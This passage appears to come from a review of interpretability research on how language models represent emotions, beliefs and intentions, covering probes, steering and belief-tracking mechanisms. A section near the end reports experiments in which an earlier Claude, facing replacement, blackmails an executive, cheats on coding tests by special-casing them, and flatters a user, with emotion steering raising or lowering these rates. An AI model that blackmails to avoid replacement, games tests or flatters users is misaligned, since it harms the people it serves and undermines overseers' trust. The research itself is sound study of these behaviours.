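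The similarities between directions also suggest how one speaker might react to the other's emotion. The present-speaker directions closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry" and "guilty" (cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.36) and "docile" (0.33). For a frightened other speaker, the closest was "valiant," but "afraid" was also among the closest, which may reflect fear partly spreading from one speaker to the other. For a nervous other speaker, the closest were "impatient" and "grumpy," which would be unhelpful reactions.

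Some results fit this pattern less well. The closest matches to a happy speaker included "disgusted" and "horrified." Steering with the other-speaker direction for surprise made Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership. The researchers closely compared directions for only six emotions, which they chose for their clear steering effects, so the examples probably make the pattern look more consistent than it is.

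Across all the emotions, the researchers found that high arousal in one speaker went with lower arousal in the other (a correlation of −0.47), while valence showed no such relation (0.07). They suggest that Claude may have learned to balance the intensity of a conversation. But Claude also wrote the dialogues, and it may have written calm replies to an excited person more convincingly than excited ones. Randomly assigning the emotions doesn't prevent this, because it controls only what Claude is asked to write.

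This mixture makes it harder to read a user's mood while the Assistant is talking. A high score for "the other speaker is angry" might partly measure an apology the model is about to make. Researchers could separate the two with dialogues in which the Assistant recognizes the user's anger but has no reason to apologize.

### How a feeling comes back

People in a conversation also talk about others who aren't present. The researchers wrote 16 passages that each say two people feel different emotions, then mention both people again. For instance, a passage might say that Maria is furious but her brother is calm. At each emotion word, the score for the matching emotion was high from the early layers onward. At the later mention of Maria, the anger score would be low in the early layers and rise in the later ones, while the calm score would stay low.

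Claude evidently connects each emotion with the right person and retrieves it when that person is mentioned again. This doesn't show whether the emotion was present all along in a form that the ordinary directions don't detect.

To find out, the researchers looked for a representation of a character's mood that lasts through everything the character says. They took dialogues that began with a description of how a character felt and trained a probe to identify that emotion from the character's turns. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7 percent of the time. The table gives its accuracy on dialogues held out from training.

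| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it and displays another | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story about a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Surprisingly, the probe did better when characters hid their emotion than when they expressed it, which may be due to how the researchers made the dialogues. In four of the conditions, a model wrote the character's words after being told the emotion, so its word choice could contain clues even when the character was supposed to reveal nothing. For the neutral topics, the researchers added a description of the emotion to existing everyday dialogues, whose wording couldn't depend on it. Accuracy there was much lower but still almost six times chance, so the probed model did carry some information from the description to the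 character's later words. However, the description named the emotion, so the model may have carried forward that word rather than a representation of the character's mood.

This probe failed on ordinary documents, apparently because it had overfitted. The researchers concluded that if Claude does keep a lasting record of a character's mood, the record is either in a form that a linear probe can't read or stored in the earlier text, where attention can retrieve it.

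### Keeping a mood in storage

Attention heads select information from earlier tokens by a kind of matching. Each earlier token *i* has a key *k*ᵢ, which works like a label, and a value *v*ᵢ, which holds the content. The current token has a query *q*, and an attention head computes

*w*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)
output = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *v*ᵢ

where *d* is the length of the key. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies.

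Suppose the user who lost a job spends the next ten messages asking about tax forms and then writes, "How do I tell my family?" The tokens about tax forms don't need to carry any sadness. At the new question, an attention head could retrieve the information about the job loss by forming a query that matches the keys around "fired". A person who had just lost a job would usually stay sad while filling in the forms. Sofroniew and colleagues think this difference comes from the architecture, because a brain has to maintain a state through continuous activity, whereas a transformer can look up information from earlier tokens when it is relevant.

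The retrieval of Maria's anger fits this account but doesn't prove it, since the researchers didn't show that attention to the earlier sentence caused the score to rise. Blocking attention from the later mention of Maria to the sentence about her anger would test this. If the score still rose, the information must have taken another route, perhaps through the tokens in between.

### Emotions that a speaker doesn't show

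The user might also hide an emotion by saying, "Honestly, I'm fine." To study such cases, the researchers generated dialogues in which a speaker feels one of 15 emotions and displays another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 pairs. In one, Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and is desperate about medical bills, but calmly says that the colleague will do well. The researchers then grouped the dialogues by concealed emotion and used the same averaging method as before to get a new set of directions.

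The researchers concluded that these directions represent "emotion deflection," in which the situation implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express, rather than hidden feelings. In other documents, the direction for anger deflection was active where people said things like "I am not angry." Steering supports this reading. When Claude continued a conversation with a man grieving for his grandmother, it normally had him say that he felt lost without her. Adding the direction for sadness deflection made him say he was fine and needed to be alone, while subtracting the ordinary "sad" direction made him say he was excited.

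The deflection directions have little in common with the ordinary directions for the same emotions. They are more similar to the directions for the emotions that people display instead, such as "docile" and "hurt" for deflected anger. But displayed emotions account for only part of them. After the researchers removed the components that hold 99 percent of the variance in the story-based directions, each deflection direction kept about 80 percent of its length.

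When users insulted Claude, it answered calmly, and the deflection direction for anger was active during the reply while the ordinary anger direction was not. When users described an injustice, such as a scammer taking an elderly woman's savings, the deflection direction stayed inactive and Claude expressed its negative reaction openly. The result shows that Claude represents a mismatch between a provocation and a calm answer, but it doesn't show that insults make Claude secretly angry. The direction was also active on some strongly positive messages, and the researchers can't explain why. The deflection directions for pleasant emotions were hard to interpret.

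For the same reasons, the deflection direction cannot yet be used to tell whether a user who claims to be fine really is. In the generated dialogues, a description specified what the speaker felt. A real user who says "I'm fine" after losing a job may be hiding despair or may have wanted to leave for years. The direction could activate in both cases, because losing a job suggests distress whatever the user actually feels.

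### How training changes the Assistant's side

A base model can already continue a conversation between a human and an assistant, so the researchers compared the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the post-trained one. They gave both versions neutral questions and emotionally charged messages, and scored the same directions at the colon before the reply. The table shows some of the largest changes, along with "serene." The scores are all small because they are cosine similarities.

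| Direction | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| Vulnerable | 0.009 | 0.038 | +0.029 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

The researchers describe this as a shift toward less pleasant and less aroused states. Exuberance clearly dropped, but the other changes were more mixed. "Thankful" and "peaceful" rose along with "gloomy" and "sad," and so did "anxious" and "distressed," which are not low in arousal. "Angry" hardly changed.

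The changes were similar for neutral and charged messages, with a correlation of 0.90. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the Assistant's general tone more than its reactions to particular topics. The replies also changed. For example, one user had stopped talking to most people and wanted Claude to promise not to suggest that they spend less time with Claude. The base model first wrote that it was honored by the user's trust and then raised concerns, while the post-trained model raised them immediately.

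This comparison assumes that each direction means the same thing before and after post-training. Hollowell's results on Gemma partly support this, since post-training changed the main emotion axes only slightly. A bigger limitation is that scores at the colon mostly predict the reply, so they show how the Assistant's tone changed but not whether post-training also changed how Claude represents the user's feelings.

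### What models assume about their users

Other research tries to read a model's overall representation of its user, but has focused more on who users are than on how they feel. An early example was a dashboard for Llama 2 Chat 13B that used probes to display the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let the user change them.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, covered many more user attributes. They built a dataset with 80 categories of attributes for two Llama 3.1 models, using 74 to train decoders, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and holding out the other six for testing. In their opening example, a model infers something close to a feeling, that a user is paranoid, and then reinforces the user's fears. But the attributes they test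 in detail are mainly demographic, such as gender, religion and occupation. In one example, a user writes about feeling anxious while shopping for clothes, and the attribute to infer is the user's gender.

Their method could still be useful for studying feelings, because it separates what is true of a user from what the model assumes. They infer the assumption from the model's behavior. If a user asks what to wear to a wedding and the model suggests a dress, it has probably assumed that the user is a woman. In real conversations, the decoder matched users' reported gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked the model to guess. It matched the model's assumption 73 percent of the time. Assumptions about feelings would be harder to infer from behavior. A comforting reply doesn't show that the model has assumed the user is sad, since "loving" rose before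 all eight of Claude's replies.

Other work focuses on different attributes. Huang (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, reports that a similar trained assistant can accurately reveal hidden user attributes, and *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) studies beliefs over several turns. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studied gender in Llama 3.2 3B. A probe could identify the gender of the name at the end of a message with up to 71.7 percent accuracy (chance is 50 percent), but the name did not affect the replies. Gender-associated wording was much easier to read from the activations and did affect the replies. A model might likewise hold information about a user's mood that does not affect its answer.

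A more basic worry is that a probe may learn about the user's words rather than about anything the model has inferred. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe's accuracy can't show by itself that a model has inferred anything about its user, because word counts alone may be enough to predict the user's attributes. Suppose word counts identify an attribute 80 percent of the time and the best possible method does so 90 percent of the time. A probe with 82 percent accuracy has achieved only a fifth of the possible improvement over word counts. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, one of them about users' demographics, using a baseline computed from the text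 alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

The same check matters for feelings, since even a simple word counter could classify the user as unhappy from "fired" and "no warning". A better test would use two people who describe losing the same job in nearly the same words. One would be devastated and the other relieved, but only something they said much earlier would show the difference. Researchers could then check whether the activations at the end of each message match the feelings that person reports.

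## How do models represent what people believe and intend?

People's feelings often depend on what they believe, and their beliefs can be false. A user who wrongly thinks their boss has fired them will be as upset as someone who really has lost a job. To understand this user, a reader has to keep what happened apart from what the user thinks happened. Psychologists test this ability with the false-belief task, which uses stories like this one:

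Priya leaves her umbrella in the closet and goes to lunch. While she is out, Tom moves it to the car.

In a false-belief story, Tom moves an umbrella from the closet to the car without Priya seeing, so she thinks it is still in the closet. A reader who tracks only the umbrella's location will expect her to look in the car. In the true-belief version, Priya watches Tom move the umbrella and knows where it is. Researchers need both versions because a model that always answered "closet" would pass the false-belief version without tracking anyone's belief.

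### Reading beliefs from attention heads

Models represent where things are, and researchers can change those representations. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers edited a model's representation of a beaker to mark the beaker as empty. The model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of both what is true in a story and what a character believes, using stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor noticing. The researchers gave Mistral 7B a story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains. They trained two probes on each attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and one to predict whether Noor would think so.

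Many attention heads carried information about the truth, but most predicted Noor's belief no better than chance. A small group in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80 percent accuracy. Some of these heads also distinguished all four combinations of whether a statement is true and whether Noor believes it, which gave the researchers a direction for "Noor believes this, but it is false."

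They steered the most informative heads along this direction by adding

α σ θ

to each head's output, where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the strength. The table shows how often Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B then identified a character's belief. The last column counts only stories where the model got both versions right, which would happen 25 percent of the time if it guessed each one independently.

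| Model | Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | Believed but false | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B | Random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek 7B | Believed but false | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering clearly improved Mistral's belief tracking. DeepSeek's result is much weaker, because steering made it more accurate on false beliefs but less accurate on true ones, and it got slightly fewer pairs right than when steered in a random direction. Steering may simply have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character is mistaken.

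The same directions had some effect on tasks they were not derived from. Mistral's score on both versions rose from 26 to 33 percent when it had to predict what a character would do, and from 16 to 22 percent when it had to infer a belief from an action. DeepSeek improved on the first task (31 to 37 percent) but not on the second (29 to 28 percent).

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended this approach to models that process video. They made 1,296 short videos with accompanying text, in which two agents move between three rooms and a closed door blocks an agent's view. Probes on many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video could distinguish correct from incorrect combinations of viewpoint and belief. Because the labels combined viewpoint and belief, these probes are weaker evidence of a separate representation of belief than the Mistral probes.

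Steering along the probe directions raised LLaVA-Next-Video's score on both versions from 0.8 to 22.0 percent, and Qwen2-VL's from 23.6 to 31.2 percent. Steering toward the all-seeing viewpoint helped less, which suggests the direction matters. People scored 99.8 percent, and LLaVA-Next-Video's 22.0 percent is still below what independent guessing would achieve. The video models therefore contain some information about who saw what, but steering did not make their answers reliable.

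### Looking up a belief

A probe can find a belief without showing how the model worked it out. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied the process itself, mainly in Llama 3 70B. They found that the model stores information at words in the story and retrieves it when a question calls for it. They call this a lookback. Applied to Priya's umbrella, it would work like this:

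1. The model marks characters, objects and places by their order in the story. Priya is the first character and Tom the second, while the closet is the first place and the car the second. The marks are called ordering IDs, and appear on the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "closet," the model stores the marks for Priya and the umbrella together with the mark for "first place." At "car," it stores the marks for Tom and the umbrella with "second place." This happens in layers 33 to 38.
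3. The question "Where does Priya think the umbrella is?" brings the marks for Priya and the umbrella to the last token. Attention matches them with the marks stored at "closet" and retrieves "first place."
4. The last token carries "first place" through layers 34 to 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses it to retrieve the word "closet."

The model processes the story before the question. By storing marks that a later question can match, it avoids computing every possible answer in advance.

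The best evidence for the last step comes from an experiment that copied activations between two stories. In the first, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In the second, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second story into the first. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea," so the activation already contained the word. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer," which was wrong for both stories. At those layers, the activation evidently meant "the first drink," which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

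The model uses another lookback to handle visibility. If the story adds that Priya can see what Tom does, the model creates a mark for that relationship in the sentence that describes it. Between layers 24 and 31, as the model processes the question, it uses this mark to retrieve information that lets it add what Tom did to what Priya knows. The researchers are less sure exactly what this lookback retrieves, because their stories had only two characters.

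The umbrella story also goes slightly beyond their main experiments, in which each character handled a different object. Each experiment used 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how it succeeds but not why it sometimes fails. The researchers report similar results in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B.

When the researchers changed the stored marks, the model retrieved a different answer. This is the kind of causal evidence that was missing for Maria's anger.

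### Choosing between belief and reality

If Priya is wrong about where the umbrella is, "Where does Priya think the umbrella is?" and "Where is the umbrella?" have different answers. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how a model chooses between the two answers in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," and varied the order of the sentences so that the model couldn't succeed by always repeating the last color.

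The researchers first searched for a small set of directions that controls which color the model reports. If copying the activation along these directions from another text changes the model's answer from "blue" to "green," the directions carry the color. Directions found using questions about Anna's belief had 87 to 95 percent as much control over answers to questions about reality. The researchers conclude that the model has a general "slot" for the color, which doesn't distinguish between believed and real colors.

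The model chooses between the real color and the color Anna believes in while processing the question. The researchers took part of an activation from another text, in which someone believed in a different color, and inserted it at the end of a question that the model would normally answer with the real color. The model then answered with the color Anna believed in, and never with the color from the other text. The inserted part therefore carried an instruction to report the belief, not the belief itself. The researchers call the transferred directions a router.

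Belief and reality have separate routers, and using the wrong one produced at most 28 percent of the effect. The model also seems to use these routers in normal operation. Ablating the belief router in OLMo-2 7B cut accuracy on belief questions from 95.6 percent to zero, and ablating the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100 percent to 2.2 percent. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

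The slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. In another test, an observer sees one of two people paint a cup, and the question is what color the observer thinks it is. Changing whom the observer sees changed the model's answer in about 99 percent of cases. Directions found using inferred beliefs also controlled beliefs stated in the text, and vice versa, though the effect was weaker in one of the post-trained models.

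A probe alone would have been misleading. At the color word, a probe in Qwen2.5 7B identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the directions that controlled the color there did not select between the two, and the slot did not depend on the information the probe detected.

These mechanisms may not be specific to minds. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same mechanisms handle fictional, counterfactual and past situations. A model could treat "Priya thinks" much like "in the novel" or "last year," as a label for which version of the facts to report. Such a label would be enough to answer the umbrella question, but understanding a person also requires knowing how their beliefs combine with what they want.

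Some evidence suggests that models have components that specialize in belief. *Mechanist* (2026), a paper on an AI system that looks for mechanisms in other models, reports "belief heads" in the Pythia models and in OLMo. During Pythia 1B's training, the model's ability to handle beliefs changed along with the effect of switching these heads off. The paper also finds separate heads for personal and attributed beliefs. It is unclear whether the belief heads are part of the router, because the two studies used different methods and models.

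### What someone wants

To predict what Priya will do, a model also needs information about whether she wants the umbrella. In the Mistral experiments, the belief directions were sensitive to words about the character's desires and first actions, as well as to the event and whether the character noticed it. But the researchers did not train a probe for desires.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, trained probes to detect users' intentions. In the test messages, a user shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The messages come in pairs that end with identical words, and only an earlier sentence shows what the user wants. Kwon trained the probes on seven ways of phrasing each intention and tested them on an eighth.

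In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe's accuracy rose from 74 percent at layer 6 to 100 percent at layer 24, while a classifier that used only the words in the message scored 48 percent. Probes also reached 100 percent in five other models. They reached 99 percent in base versions of two models, so the representation doesn't depend on training the model as an assistant.

When the user only implied what they wanted, for instance by saying the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio, accuracy was 87 to 95 percent. The words alone gave 65 percent in these cases, so wording could explain some of the probe's accuracy. A birthday present also sounds warmer than a portfolio, so Kwon checked whether the probe was detecting warmth by training it on warm messages and testing it on neutral ones. Its accuracy fell from nearly perfect to between 63 and 83 percent, which is still above chance.

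Kwon read the activations just before the reply, where they could reflect what the model is about to write as well as what the user wants. In Claude, emotion scores at that position mostly predicted the reply. But the upcoming reply can't fully explain Kwon's result, because Qwen2.5 3B offered unwanted feedback on 35 percent of the messages that called for recognition, even though the probe identified the user's intention every time.

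Steering the model toward recognition reduced unwanted feedback to 2 percent, but it also reduced explicitly requested feedback from 77 to 7 percent. Kwon argues that the direction represents the user's intention and not a general tendency to give feedback, partly because it is nearly perpendicular to a direction that predicts feedback. The drop in requested feedback makes this hard to accept without further tests. When Kwon repeated the experiment with users who wanted either emotional support or help, probes identified the intention 71 to 86 percent of the time, but steering worked no better than steering in random directions.

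Other work on goals concerns what a model itself is about to do. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave Qwen2.5-Coder 32B programming tasks with several steps and found 122 attention heads that carry information about the next step. The researchers could use these heads to produce a correct description of a step more than 90 percent of the time, three tokens before the code for that step began. They could also copy the information from a Python program into a C++ program, and the model would carry out the same step in C++.

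The model doesn't seem to carry the goal forward from token to token. The researchers propose that it repeatedly rereads the task and what it has already written to work out what remains. This resembles the lookbacks for belief, and a model might represent Priya's plans similarly. But the experiments didn't test whether a model can track another person's plans, and it may not be able to even if it can track its own next line of code.

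There is less evidence on desires and intentions than on beliefs, partly because they are harder to isolate. Researchers can separate a belief from reality by making it false, as in a story where a character thinks her keys are in the closet but they are somewhere else. A desire has no such contrast, and it usually affects the words, tone and actions in a story. As Kwon points out, people can't ask to vent without using words that sound like venting, so a simple word counter can identify that intention fairly well. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing two stories in which a character says and does the same things for different reasons, which only an earlier passage reveals. If Priya goes to the closet for her umbrella in one story and for her coat in the other, they could check whether the model's activations differ as she opens the door.

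### Maps of the mind

Psychologists have also mapped mental states other than emotions. In a 2016 brain-imaging study, Diana Tamir and colleagues found that three dimensions helped predict brain activity in people thinking about others' mental states: rationality (whether a state involves more thinking or more feeling), social impact (how strongly it affects other people) and valence.

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied how people perceive whole minds rather than single mental states. In their 2007 study, people compared characters such as a baby, a robot and God on various mental capacities. The judgments mainly reflected two dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel things such as hunger and fear) and agency (the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself). People saw God, for example, as having a lot of agency but little experience.

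None of the model studies described here tests either map directly. The emotion directions in Claude and Gemma fit the valence part of Tamir's map, but we can't learn much about rationality from them because the list of 171 words contains only emotions, such as "nervous," and leaves out states such as "planning." Claude's second component, which ran from serene and reflective to angry and playful, could reflect rationality as well as arousal. Separating the two would require ratings of both.

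To test Tamir's map properly, researchers would need to extract directions for a wider range of states, such as planning, doubting, craving and pitying, and compare their components with ratings of all three dimensions. To test the map of agency and experience, they could write the same sentences about a baby, an adult and a robot. If a model has learned people's assumptions, "afraid" should produce a weaker fear score for the robot, and "planning" a weaker planning score for the baby. In the dialogues written for Claude, renaming the human and the AI assistant "Person 1" and "Person 2" barely changed the emotion directions. This hints that the kind of speaker may affect the model's representations less than it affects people's judgments, but those experiments were not designed to compare kinds of minds.

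### Strong scores and small changes

*Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, reports that the leading models match human performance on many standard tests of theory of mind. It also reports that simple changes to a test can make this performance collapse.

The dispute over what such scores mean began with older models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorized them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to such tasks could make GPT-3.5 fail. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still often answered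 as if they couldn't.

This failure has at least two possible explanations. The model may have recognized a familiar type of story and repeated the usual answer, or it may track beliefs properly but fail to work out that people can see through a transparent bag. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes research that traced many such errors to the second kind of problem, a limited understanding of the physical world. However, *OmniToM* (2026) describes models that could identify what a person had seen but still struggled to infer what the person believed.

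The experiments on lookbacks and routers don't settle the dispute, because their stories state who can see what. They show that models can infer Carol's belief from "Carol sees Anna but not Ben", which is more than repeating a familiar answer, but not whether a model can infer what someone sees from "the bag is transparent".

Steele and colleagues also show how a badly designed test can inflate a score. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks another believes. When the text mentioned only one color, the model was right 94 percent of the time, but it could have just repeated that color. When the text mentioned two, the model usually chose the real color, and its accuracy fell to 28 percent, below the 50 percent that guessing between them would give.

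Some larger models make the opposite mistake and answer as if people are wrong even when they aren't. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o both video and text, it answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6.2 percent of the true-belief questions, where the character could see what had happened through an open door. Llama 3.3 70B, which received only text, scored 100 percent on the false-belief questions and zero on the true-belief ones. Both models would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that used only false-belief stories. Neither is among today's leading models, but van Duijn and colleagues cite 2026 research that found the same tendency. The mistake isn't inevitable, since Doubao 1.5 Pro got all the text questions right.

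Models' internal representations of belief can also be brittle. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study by Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues in which the representation of the true situation was fairly stable, but the representation of another person's belief changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. Belief representations were more reliable in larger and post-trained models. Some wrong answers may therefore come from a poor representation of the belief, not just from a failure to use a good one.

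### Knowing a belief and acting on it

Even a model that can say what a character believes may not use that belief to predict what the character will do. In the BigToM results that Zhu and colleagues list, GPT-4 correctly named a character's false belief 98 percent of the time but predicted the resulting action only 81 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 69 and 19 percent. These models date from 2023, and newer ones probably score higher, but van Duijn and colleagues still considered the gap between predicting mental states and acting on those predictions a problem in 2026.

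There are three possible explanations for why a model might not take another person's beliefs into account when it acts. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless prompted, or its representation of the belief may not be connected to the process that selects an action. Prompting a model to consider the other person's thoughts before acting can improve its behavior, which supports the second explanation. The model may use its representations of beliefs only when a situation resembles a theory-of-mind test.

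A similar gap exists between a model's information about its own surroundings and its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was and what it was carrying, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then computed

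gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action)

with both expectations based on the decoded belief. Suppose the belief gives an 80 percent chance that a door is open, and going through it is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is locked. Trying the door then has an expected value of 0.8. If the model instead takes a detour worth 0.5, the gap is 0.3.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterward, although the probes read its position less accurately after reasoning. This suggests that reasoning helped the model act on the information it had, rather than giving it better information. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the inferred values predicted only 29 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45 percent afterward, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. In three cases, the model correctly reported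 that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

For beliefs about other people, van Duijn and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, which they believe nobody has done. A model would play a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, where players see one another's cards but not their own, so a good move depends on what the other players know. During the game, researchers would change the model's representation of another player's belief without asking the model about beliefs. If the model's moves changed to suit the new belief, the representation would be connected to its actions. If only its answers to later questions changed, the third explanation would be more likely.

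## Do these representations do what emotions do?

The card-game experiment on beliefs is still a proposal, but researchers have done something similar with emotions. When they changed emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it chose between activities, handled company email and wrote code, its behavior changed. Whether this means the directions work like emotions depends on what an emotion is supposed to do.

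Saying that a model has a fear direction can mean only that researchers can read fear from its activations. It can also mean that changing the activations along that direction changes the model's output. The strongest claim is that the direction plays the role in the model that fear plays in a person.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behavior that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that arise from internal representations of emotion concepts. Under this definition, the representations must change behavior in humanlike ways, but Claude need not feel anything and its mechanisms need not resemble a brain's. Goldenberg and Gross think the term implies more, because a functional emotion should also serve the functions that emotions serve in people.

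### What Claude says it prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, ranging from pleasant to harmful, and asked Claude which activity it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

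They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active each emotion direction was on the words describing the activity. The "blissful" score correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74.

To test whether the directions affect the choices, they steered Claude on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing an activity that scores *d* points more than its rival is

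1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If Claude had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, steering one of them with the "blissful" direction would make Claude choose it about 77 percent of the time, and steering it with the "hostile" direction would reduce that to about 15 percent. Across the 35 directions the researchers tried, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the direction had predicted preferences before steering. This makes it unlikely that the changes came from a general disruption of the model.

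It is less clear what the steering changed. Steering toward "hostile" on the words "format data into tables" may make Claude read the activity itself as hostile and avoid it for that reason. Claude also only said which activity it preferred and never had to do one.

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of this research, describes a related experiment by Gilg and colleagues. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that tracks how much the model prefers a task, and steering along it could make the model choose a task it otherwise would not have chosen. But ablating the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, which suggests that a direction can control a choice without being necessary for it. Steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model.

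### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments on conduct tested what Claude did, without asking about its preferences or feelings. In one test, Claude plays Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it, that an executive named Kyle controls the replacement, and that Kyle is having an affair, which Alex could use to blackmail him. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognizes such tests so well that it never blackmails Kyle.

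In another test, Claude has to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The test lists happen to contain evenly spaced numbers, so Claude can cheat by checking a few entries and applying a formula. This passes the tests but gives wrong sums for many other lists. The table shows how often Claude misbehaved when the researchers added or subtracted a direction scaled to 5 percent of a typical activation's length.

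| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

On seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when strongly steered toward it.

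Steering could change Claude's behavior without making its writing clearly emotional. Reducing "calm" made Claude's reasoning on the adding task visibly agitated, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Increasing "desperate" led Claude to cheat just as often, but the researchers saw no clear sign of desperation or any other emotion in the text.

Other directions had effects that a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant can't explain. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding a little "angry" increased it, but adding a lot made Claude reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and Claude then expressed few moral reservations. People who are furious or not nervous might behave in similar ways, although human parallels are easy to find after seeing a result.

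The researchers also tested sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. In one test, a user claimed to paint events before they happened. Claude normally answered that people remember coincidences and forget misses. When the researchers added more of the "loving" representation, Claude suggested that the user might have "extraordinary intuition" and encouraged them to paint with intention instead of fearing their gift. Adding "loving," "happy" or "calm" generally made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it harsher.

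These results show that the directions can change behavior, but they are weaker evidence that Claude relies on them when nobody interferes. The "desperate" score was higher on the versions of the blackmail test that produced more blackmail, but there were only six versions, and a more threatening situation could raise both the score and the rate of blackmail. Subtracting a direction also differs from removing it, because subtraction can push an activation well below its normal level. In two Qwen models, removing emotion directions harmed sentiment judgments little more than other removals of the same size did.

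### Does steering work by making certain words likelier?

Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which they call lexical mediation. Some behaviors depend heavily on a few words. If the model represents those words as having a particular valence or arousal, steering toward it makes the words, and therefore the behavior, more likely.

A language model scores each possible next word *t* by multiplying its final activation *h* with a list of numbers *u*ₜ that belongs to the word. Leaving aside a rescaling step, adding a direction *w* at strength α gives

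new score = *u*ₜ · *h* + α (*u*ₜ · *w*)

The second term doesn't depend on the topic of the conversation. Suppose a model is asked whether paintings can predict the future, and it has a 20 percent chance of answering "yes" and an 80 percent chance of "no." If steering raises the score of "yes" by 1 relative to "no," the chance of "yes" rises to about 40 percent. The model would agree more often without evaluating the claim any differently.

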